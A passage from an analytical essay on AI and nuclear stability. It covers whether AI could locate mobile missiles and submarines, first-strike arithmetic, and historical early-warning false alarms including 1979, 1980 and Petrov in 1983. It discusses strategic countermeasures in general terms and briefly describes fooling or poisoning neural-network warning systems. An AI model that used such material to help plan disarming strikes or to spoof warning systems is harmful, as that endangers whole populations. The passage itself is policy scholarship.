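The model leaves out several options. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, objected in the late 1980s that a state in a crisis can also concede. Suppose that conceding costs 20. A state with L at 60 would concede once q passed 0.2, long before it had any reason to strike. Its enemy can work this out too, and so has less reason to fear a first strike. Powell's objection is strong for disputes over an island or a blockade. It is weaker if leaders believe their own survival is at stake, since conceding may then cost more than L, or if they think a nuclear attack will come even if they concede. The model also gives the state only one moment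 to choose, whereas real leaders can wait for more information, talk to the other side or, if their forces are secure, absorb an attack and answer it later.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

AI matters to this model mainly because it might reduce L. Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known argument that technology was already reducing it, in *The New Era of Counterforce*. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would leave about 182 standing at the 1985 rate and 20 at today's rate. With two warheads per silo, today's rate would leave about two standing if the warheads' failures were independent.

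That improvement came from better guidance and navigation and owes little to AI. Attackers don't need to search for silos, because silos don't move, although the defender can still empty them by launching before the warheads land. AI matters more for mobile missiles and submarines, which depend on concealment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made hidden forces easier to find.

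The argument that AI will complete this change has four premises:

1. Sensors can watch the places where the weapons hide.
2. Software can pick the weapons out of what the sensors record.
3. Warheads can arrive before the weapons have moved.
4. The attack would destroy enough of them for leaders to consider it.

### Watching launchers on land

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. Commercial satellites can photograph almost anything of that size, but only in daylight and through fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold about 30% of the time over land. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

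Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. It would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Congress had already cancelled an earlier programme over cost.

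Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds ones that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 satellites would have covered, so matching that system would take some 2,100 of them and cost $10–21 billion before launch. That is cheaper than the 2007 system, but the saving is proportionally smaller than for a single satellite. A rich state could afford it, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently. The first premise is therefore plausible on land, where the main obstacles are money and launch capacity.

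### Picking out the right truck

Satellites on this scale would produce far more data than human analysts could examine, and examining it is the part of the problem best suited to machine learning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction. They grant that the task is a classic case of pattern recognition. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. Software could also combine radar images with intercepted radio signals and reports from aircraft to shrink the area an attacker has to search.

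Missile trucks are so rare among ordinary lorries that even a very good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that a country has 100 missile trucks among 300,000 ordinary heavy lorries, and that a classifier detects 99% of the missile trucks and wrongly flags only one ordinary lorry in a thousand. It would flag 99 missile trucks and about 300 ordinary lorries, and miss one missile truck. The attacker could rule out many of the false alarms by tracking each flagged vehicle over time, but would then have to follow about 400 vehicles without a break.

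The defender can also deliberately make its mobile missiles harder to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an analyst couldn't have told it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. They add that a state could deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce convincing fake communications. Much simpler methods also work, such as driving at night or under cloud, stopping in tunnels and under bridges, or hanging netting over roads.

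MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that much of the scholarship vastly underestimates how hard mobile missiles are to track because of an unstated assumption that crews will operate them badly. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, concluded that cheap countermeasures make space-based radar unlikely to threaten mobile missiles enough to affect strategic stability.

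According to Lalwani, Edward Geist of RAND argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could improve deception enough to offset its benefits to surveillance. Winter-Levy says Geist also claims that some of these search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though he himself would not necessarily go that far. Winter-Levy's caution seems right, because intractability results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, and an attacker might manage with good approximations. In 2026 AI systems have also broken several assumptions about which problems are hard. Deception is a better reason for doubt, because it removes the information from the data before any algorithm processes it.

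Recent wars show that determined attackers can now hunt mobile weapons with some success. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, which badly damaged Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. In the 2026 war, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead found them. But these campaigns lasted days or months, so attackers could return for launchers they had missed. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to destroy its launchers on the first day.

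### Finding submarines

Submarines are the stronger test of the argument, because one can carry enough warheads to ruin a country. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mostly on sound to find submarines. The ocean is noisy and getting noisier, and submarines have become quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

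AI might help to find submarines by combining faint traces from many sources, such as sonar, the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, but the evidence on wakes is discouraging. Fetter and Sankaran say that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10–20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these if it focused on the right spot, but that requires already knowing where the submarine is. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface wave, so better software would not help.

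Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. He thinks algorithms face basic limits when data are noisy and deliberately deceptive, including the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. He also argues that new underwater technology helps the defender first, because a state can install and repair sensors, mines and underwater drones much more easily near its own coast than across an ocean.

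His evidence applies differently to different countries. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in protected waters near home, where aircraft, ships and attack submarines can threaten anyone who comes looking. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) objected that Lieber and Press had no valid technical basis for their conclusion, but the objection concerned the American submarine force, which is the hardest case for Lieber and Press. Small fleets are a better case for them, since a state with one submarine at sea loses its whole deterrent if a rival finds it.

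The Cold War also shows that a great power's submarines can lose their cover for years. Lieber and Press report that during parts of that period the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that sensor networks in such chokepoints could give early warning of passing submarines. The American advantage in the Cold War, however, never extended to the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

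### Arriving in time

A target's location is useful to an attacker only until the target moves. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could go up to 30 kilometres in any direction during a land-based missile's half-hour flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the warhead takes ten minutes, the circle shrinks by almost nine-tenths, to about 310 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads and terrain limit where the launcher can go, but the relation holds roughly.

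Fast retargeting therefore matters a lot. Software that passed a launcher's new position to a missile crew in seconds would remove some of the delay, but most of it is the missile's flight time. A weapon that could accept new coordinates in flight would help more, provided the satellite kept the launcher in view and communications kept working under attack from both sides. Winter-Levy notes that public studies usually assume the attacker would use nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher could be. In that case, AI would help mostly by reducing the number of warheads needed.

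### How good the strike has to be

An attacker can be very likely to destroy each weapon and still have a poor chance of destroying all of them. If the attacker destroys each of n weapons with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 | All 100 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
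| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Real outcomes would not be independent, because a disguise that fooled the attacker's software would probably work for every launcher that used it. This makes both complete success and widespread failure more likely than the table implies, and the attacker can't find out which to expect. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the actual targets. Fetter and Sankaran add that a sensible defender would not show all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so the attacker could not test its algorithms against all of them before a war.

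An attacker might hope that missile defences would intercept any enemy missiles that survived its first strike. Winter-Levy estimates that an American system could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thinks it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might delay retaliation, but it is hard to test without alerting the victim. Cutting communications would not reliably prevent retaliation either, because British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

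Analysts disagree about whether a first strike is of any use unless it destroys every enemy weapon. Most academic theorists say it isn't, because even if only 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons survived, they would still devastate the United States. American governments have long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

The model above suggests that both views can be right, but about different decisions. When the alternative is peace, a strike that leaves the enemy ten warheads is insane, so the need for a near-perfect strike protects rivals from attack in peacetime. For a leader who already expects an attack, cutting the enemy's reply from 300 warheads to ten greatly lowers L, even though those ten would still cause the worst disaster in the country's history. Technical assessments that rule out a perfect strike therefore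 don't settle whether a crisis would be stable, although they do show that L is likely to stay high for a large and well-run arsenal.

### The argument from an AI lead

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) concedes that a disarming strike has always been too expensive, but argues that AI could make it affordable. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state could then build thousands of radar satellites, drones to trail each submarine, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors before its rival could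 respond.

Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and overheads such as law, finance and sales for another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for nothing, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by around 70–80%. Pimpale gives some reason to expect part of this. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, while its physical parts may cost a few thousand dollars and the rest goes mostly on engineering and testing. But in his example of a reversed cost ratio, interceptors cost $100,000 each, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and decoys are cheaper than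 either.

His more serious argument is that AI could improve faster than rivals can adapt, opening a window of vulnerability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that this could happen, but they expect testing, doctrine and politics to slow the leader down, and many countermeasures, such as netting, need no advanced technology. However, while rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors spread across an ocean, they might never learn about software that finds more in the data a state already collects. Such software could also arrive within months.

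A lead of this kind is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second-strike force, and it would threaten some states far more than others. States with large arsenals and quiet submarines have a wide margin of safety, while a state with a few dozen weapons, limited coastal defences or missiles in known places has much less. CSIS argues that China, which has put many of its new missiles in silos, is more vulnerable in the near term than its warhead numbers suggest.

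### Fear of a capability that may not exist

A state can't protect itself by assuming that its rival's software is bad. Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded in RAND's 2018 study that AI's effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on its actual capabilities. In the model, B considers an attack more likely if it thinks A's leaders believe they can find B's missiles, even if B doesn't believe they can. B may therefore prepare to strike first even when A's leaders hold no such belief.

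Uncertainty about whether AI can locate an adversary's weapons is less reassuring than sceptics suggest. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an assurance that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president probably wouldn't, and the doubt would restrain him. But Chinese leaders couldn't observe that doubt. They would see American satellites, budgets and speeches, and prudent planners would allow for the possibility that the president had believed the assurance.

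AI is especially likely to produce such misjudgements, because a rival can count ships or silos from space but can learn much less from the outside of a data centre. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and then the "missile gap" that Americans in the 1950s believed favoured the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but belief in them made the arms race worse. It also compares today's assumption that AI rewards whoever strikes first with the belief before 1914 that railways and rapid-firing artillery favoured the attacker. The artillery in fact favoured the defence, but governments discovered this only after acting on the opposite belief.

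There is also evidence that leaders need far more than a technical opportunity before they strike first. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, or when it could follow Soviet submarines. But neither case involved a leader who thought a Soviet nuclear attack was hours away, which is when reciprocal fear would matter most.

### What a threatened state might do

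A state that doubts its second-strike capability has several remedies, and most of them carry a danger of their own.

A state can disperse its forces by sending launchers out of their garrisons, bombers to other airfields and submarines to sea. Dispersed weapons are harder to destroy, but the move is visible. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival that sees the preparations may think it has one last chance to strike before the targets scatter. Keeping the forces dispersed all the time avoids this problem, but it causes more wear and more accidents, and puts more nuclear weapons on public roads.

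Keeping weapons on higher alert, including through a policy of launch on warning, reduces the chance of losing them on the ground but increases the chance of firing them by mistake. Delegating launch authority to lower commanders protects against an attack on the leadership but gives more people the power to start a war. Winter-Levy adds that launchers that drive faster to escape tracking will crash more often, and that crews that stay off the radio to avoid interception will be harder to call back.

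A larger arsenal is the simplest remedy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies it as one way to offset better tracking and as a cause of arms races, but it may also make a crisis safer. If each side can destroy 90% of the other's missiles, ten survive from an arsenal of 100 and a hundred survive from an arsenal of 1,000. Schelling noticed that, for this reason, concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice to limit missile numbers. Lieber and Press likewise warn that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, since each cut leaves fewer targets while the means of hitting them improve. The argument holds only if the attacker's forces don't grow to match, and the defender may be unable to keep up if Pimpale is right about costs.

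Pimpale also considers attacks on the AI lead itself, through the leading state's chip supplies, training data or data centres. Such sabotage would have to come before the advanced systems were built, so a government would be risking war over a capability that did not yet exist. Sabotage could also push the leading state to hide its progress, which would make its rivals more afraid.

The same technology can help the defender by reducing the fear of attack without adding warheads. Large groups of small satellites are hard to destroy, and Fetter and Sankaran expect them to make warning, navigation and communication with nuclear forces more robust. Better surveillance could also reassure each side that the other is not preparing an attack.

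In Schelling's model, even the stronger state may be safer if it makes its own surprise attack less likely to succeed and lets its rival see this. If a surprise attack works only with probability Q, restraint is stable as long as P is below 1 − Qh, a looser condition than before. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A navy could keep its submarine hunters out of certain waters, and its rival could verify this. Restraint in software is much harder to show, because a state that deleted its best tracking program could not prove that it had kept no copy.

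## Early warning, false alarms and time to decide

Launch on warning saves a state's missiles from destruction on the ground, but it means acting on weaker evidence. The state does not wait for the first explosions to confirm an attack, so it has only its sensors, its computers and the judgement of the people reading them. If they are wrong and the leader believes them, he starts a war while thinking he is responding to an attack, and nobody can recall the missiles in flight.

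### How the United States checked its warnings

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the American system for the Senate. Radars checked what the satellites reported, and a natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president.

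In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 reached the threat assessment stage, and no alarm had ever gone further.

Real objects caused two of those four alarms. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon called William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the projected track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The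 other two alarms came from inside the warning system.

### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had got into the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on an explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute. They received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's analysis, and the sensors were working normally but showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation says it took eight.

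By then ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without him on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, though he had a reason to be reassuring.

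According to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the regular display. The Archive calls newspaper claims that a man had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

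The alarms of June 1980 had a clearer cause, a faulty chip worth less than half a dollar. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within about two minutes SAC's duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

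*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first reading, but false numbers kept appearing. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference 14 minutes into the alarm and a threat assessment conference ten minutes after that. By the second call, everyone thought the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that call as a way to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. The 2023 article finds this far too generous and sees no good reason for either call. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off anyway, and the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD restored the same computer configuration to look for the fault, and the false attack reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their bombers again, although it knew by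 then that the system was producing false messages.

Sources disagree about the date of a well-known story in which Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the June alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. and the fault produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

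### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such reports. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that his screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and that the system reported the highest level of confidence. Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new.

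Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite with a very different view of the same fields, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

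The claim in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) that Petrov saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation is probably too strong. Petrov had no authority to launch, and at least three higher command centres, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed the alarm after him. The computer may have sent it to them automatically. Soviet plans at the time also appear to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone fired a missile. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it could have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. That would have been dangerous in a very tense autumn, and Petrov couldn't know what his superiors would do. But the Soviet Union's reluctance to launch on warning probably protected the world at least as much as he did.

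### Accidents in complex organisations

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system corrected its errors before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater likewise said the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of accidents. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, builds in backups and learns from its mistakes. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever their managers do. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can step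 in. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear forces fitted Perrow's theory better.

The false alarms of June 1980 are a good example. The message full of zeros was meant to check the lines, but it allowed a broken chip to produce an apparent attack. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the attack that SAC saw. The search for the fault then set off another alarm. Sagan also argued that the outcome might have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In his view, officials learned too little because they blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the design.

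The evidence on learning is mixed. After June 1980 NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. People caught every one of these alarms, as a defender of high reliability theory can point out, but they did so in peacetime, when they had good reason to doubt what they saw.

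### What an alarm is worth

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Statisticians call this the prior probability or base rate. If p is the prior, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the chance of an attack on a peacetime day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1%, as it might in a severe crisis, and the system performs the same, 10,000 days would contain 99 detected attacks and about ten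 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after it, if the false-alarm rate is 0.1% | Chance after it, if the false-alarm rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

These figures are illustrative, but the false-alarm rate isn't unrealistically high. Four threat assessment conferences in about 21 months is roughly 0.6% a day.

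Even after a tenfold cut in false alarms, which is a great engineering achievement, ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would still be false. Officers who know only about the improvement may trust the new system far too much.

No sensor measures the prior, so leaders in a crisis have to estimate it, and frightened leaders may estimate badly. Suppose a president thinks the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000. He will take an alarm to mean a 91% chance of attack when the true figure is 9%. With the better sensor, he will take it to mean a 99% chance when the true figure is 50%. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because forces are moving or because operators have made the system more sensitive. If it rises from 0.1% to 1%, an alarm with a prior of 1% means a 50% chance of attack instead of 91%.

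A second, independent sensor helps much more than a tenfold improvement to the first. If a radar with the same error rates confirms the satellite's peacetime alarm, the chance of attack rises from 1% to 91%. If the radar should have detected the missiles by then but shows nothing, the 91% chance in the crisis falls to 9%. Officers also dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 because other sensors showed nothing. But ground radars detect warheads from Russia only 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so a leader who decides earlier does so without the best evidence.

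### The case for AI in early warning

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists several writers who think AI could make early warning more accurate, including Cox and Williams in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021). According to Horowitz and colleagues, software could examine more data from more sensors than people can, help analysts dismiss false cues, and flag unusual activity even when nobody has specified in advance what to look for. It could also reassure leaders that an adversary is not preparing to attack. In the formula above, AI could lower f, raise d and make it practical to consult more independent sources.

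Even with a better classifier, a government has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise attack on their nuclear forces. The United States might therefore use the same advance to reduce false alarms, while China might use it to lower the risk of missing an attack, with as many false alarms as before. A state that is confident it can retaliate can accept a higher risk of missing an attack.

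The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in NORAD's computers and communications. The sensors had worked correctly, so a better missile classifier would have made no difference. The remedies were simple rules and extra displays. Given this history, Agahi considers AI that monitors the whole warning system for odd patterns especially useful. Such AI might have detected that a screen showed 200 missiles while the sensor data showed none, but an ordinary program could have made the same comparison.

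AI seems better suited to the 1983 alarm, which was a classification error, but a classifier can't learn to ignore a reflection that is missing from its training examples, and the satellites had joined the Soviet command system only that year. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that could confuse its satellites. AI would probably help most with sensors that have been running for years and least with new ones, though the new ones may need more help.

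Better displays could also help. Petrov's screen displayed the word "launch", although the satellite had measured a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have made him less likely to defer to the machine but would have added a step of interpretation.

### The case against

Tests provide many examples of launches, so the lack of data on real nuclear attacks matters less for recognising a launch than for judging whether an adversary is about to attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there is "zero actual data" on which signs of a coming attack would be reliable. Software could at best report that something was unusual. Messmer adds that because crises differ from peacetime, a system might misread signals when they matter most.

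It would also be hard to prove that a new system was as good as its makers hoped. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 0.01% of days, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. They can simulate more days, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 had causes that the designers had not foreseen.

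Adversaries can also deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an attacker could design inputs that a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern machine learning, misreads with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong patterns. An attacker is more likely to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing them, than to fake its own attack and risk retaliation. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. A third party might want to fake an attack, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions spoofing of this kind.

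Correlated errors seem to me the most serious of these problems.

The radar's confirmation raised the chance of attack to 91% only because its errors were independent of the satellite's. Suppose instead that both data streams pass through the same software, or through two programs trained on the same simulated attacks, and that one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also produces a false confirmation. The chance of attack after a confirmed alarm in peacetime is then 9%. Shanahan warns that errors could spread in this way across linked systems. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false attacks partly because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. Software that merges all the sensor data into one picture would remove that protection unless officers could still see the separate feeds.

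Even with separate feeds, operators may trust the wrong one. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* notes that operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers that their own sensors contradicted. An assessment from a sophisticated AI system would be harder to dismiss, and calling NORAD would not help much if NORAD didn't know how the system had produced it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a government that trusts the software completely might cut the number of watch officers, leaving no one in Petrov's position to question it. The article also considers that awareness of the risks could instead make governments more cautious about where they use AI.

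### Who gets the saved minutes

Messmer thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. If software cut three minutes from checking and briefing, and all three went to a president who would otherwise have had six minutes to decide, the president would have nine. But software can't slow the missiles down or make the radars detect them sooner.

The president would not necessarily get the three minutes that faster analysis might save. In June 1980, NORAD correctly judged the alarm to be false after about three minutes, but the alarm went on for another half an hour because of procedures and people's reluctance to end it. Faster analysis would have saved almost no time.

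Governments may also use extra time to add options. According to the National Security Archive, American radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and later satellites gave 25 to 30. In the late 1970s the United States added launch under attack, which is similar to launch on warning, to its war plans. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that this weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened. The Soviet Union also added satellites to increase its warning time from about 15 minutes to 30, and in the 1980s it worked towards being able to launch while under attack. Both governments had other reasons for these changes, including fear that an attack would destroy their silos, but the extra minutes made it easier to launch before the attack was over.

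AI could also make each side expect the other to decide faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that timelines could shrink until people have to rely on AI to keep up, and Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. This worry is less convincing once missiles are in the air, because leaders then have until the warheads arrive to decide. A rival's faster computers do not shorten that time, though faster or closer missiles would.

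The worry is much stronger before anyone has launched, because each side may fear that the other will decide first. AI could add the most time at this stage, by detecting preparations days in advance, but the evidence would also be most ambiguous. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state preparing a first strike may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch under attack.

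A government could reserve the saved minutes for deliberation, for example by forbidding officers to offer the leader a launch option until radar has confirmed the satellite report. This rule would have little downside for a state with secure submarines. A state that depends on vulnerable silos would lose some of the time it needs to launch its missiles, so the states most tempted by launch on warning are the least likely to accept such a rule.

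## Conventional war that spills over into nuclear use

A rule that leaders must wait for radar to confirm a satellite report works only while the radar is intact. In a conventional war, the other side may bomb the radar for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, explained in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how conventional attacks could lead to nuclear use. They can damage a state's nuclear forces, or its warning and command systems, even if the attacker only wants to win the conventional war. The victim sees its ability to retaliate shrinking and can't tell where the attacker means to stop. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, quote Posen's list of possible responses, which runs from a limited demonstrative use of nuclear weapons to a full-scale counterforce exchange.

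Posen had two Cold War plans in mind. NATO intended to suppress Soviet air defences over Eastern Europe so that its aircraft could reach their targets, which would also have weakened Soviet defences against nuclear bombers. The US Navy planned to send submarines into the Barents Sea, where the Soviet navy kept both attack submarines that threatened Atlantic shipping and missile submarines that carried part of the Soviet deterrent. An American crew hunting attack submarines might easily have sunk a missile submarine, which some American officials considered an advantage.

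Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, summarises Posen's causes of such escalation as the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive doctrine. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, and the other state can't be sure they were defensive. The fog of war is the shortage of timely and reliable information. The attacker's leaders may not know everything their forces have hit, and the victim may not know what it has lost or why. Under offensive doctrines, armed forces aim to destroy radars, bases and command posts early, and officers may plan these attacks without asking which targets also serve nuclear forces. If Posen is right, fighting below the nuclear threshold is less safe than one reading of the stability-instability paradox implies.

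### The hunt for submarine B-59

The American pursuit of Soviet submarines during the Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a conventional operation that nearly led to nuclear use. Four diesel submarines left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to fire the torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull.

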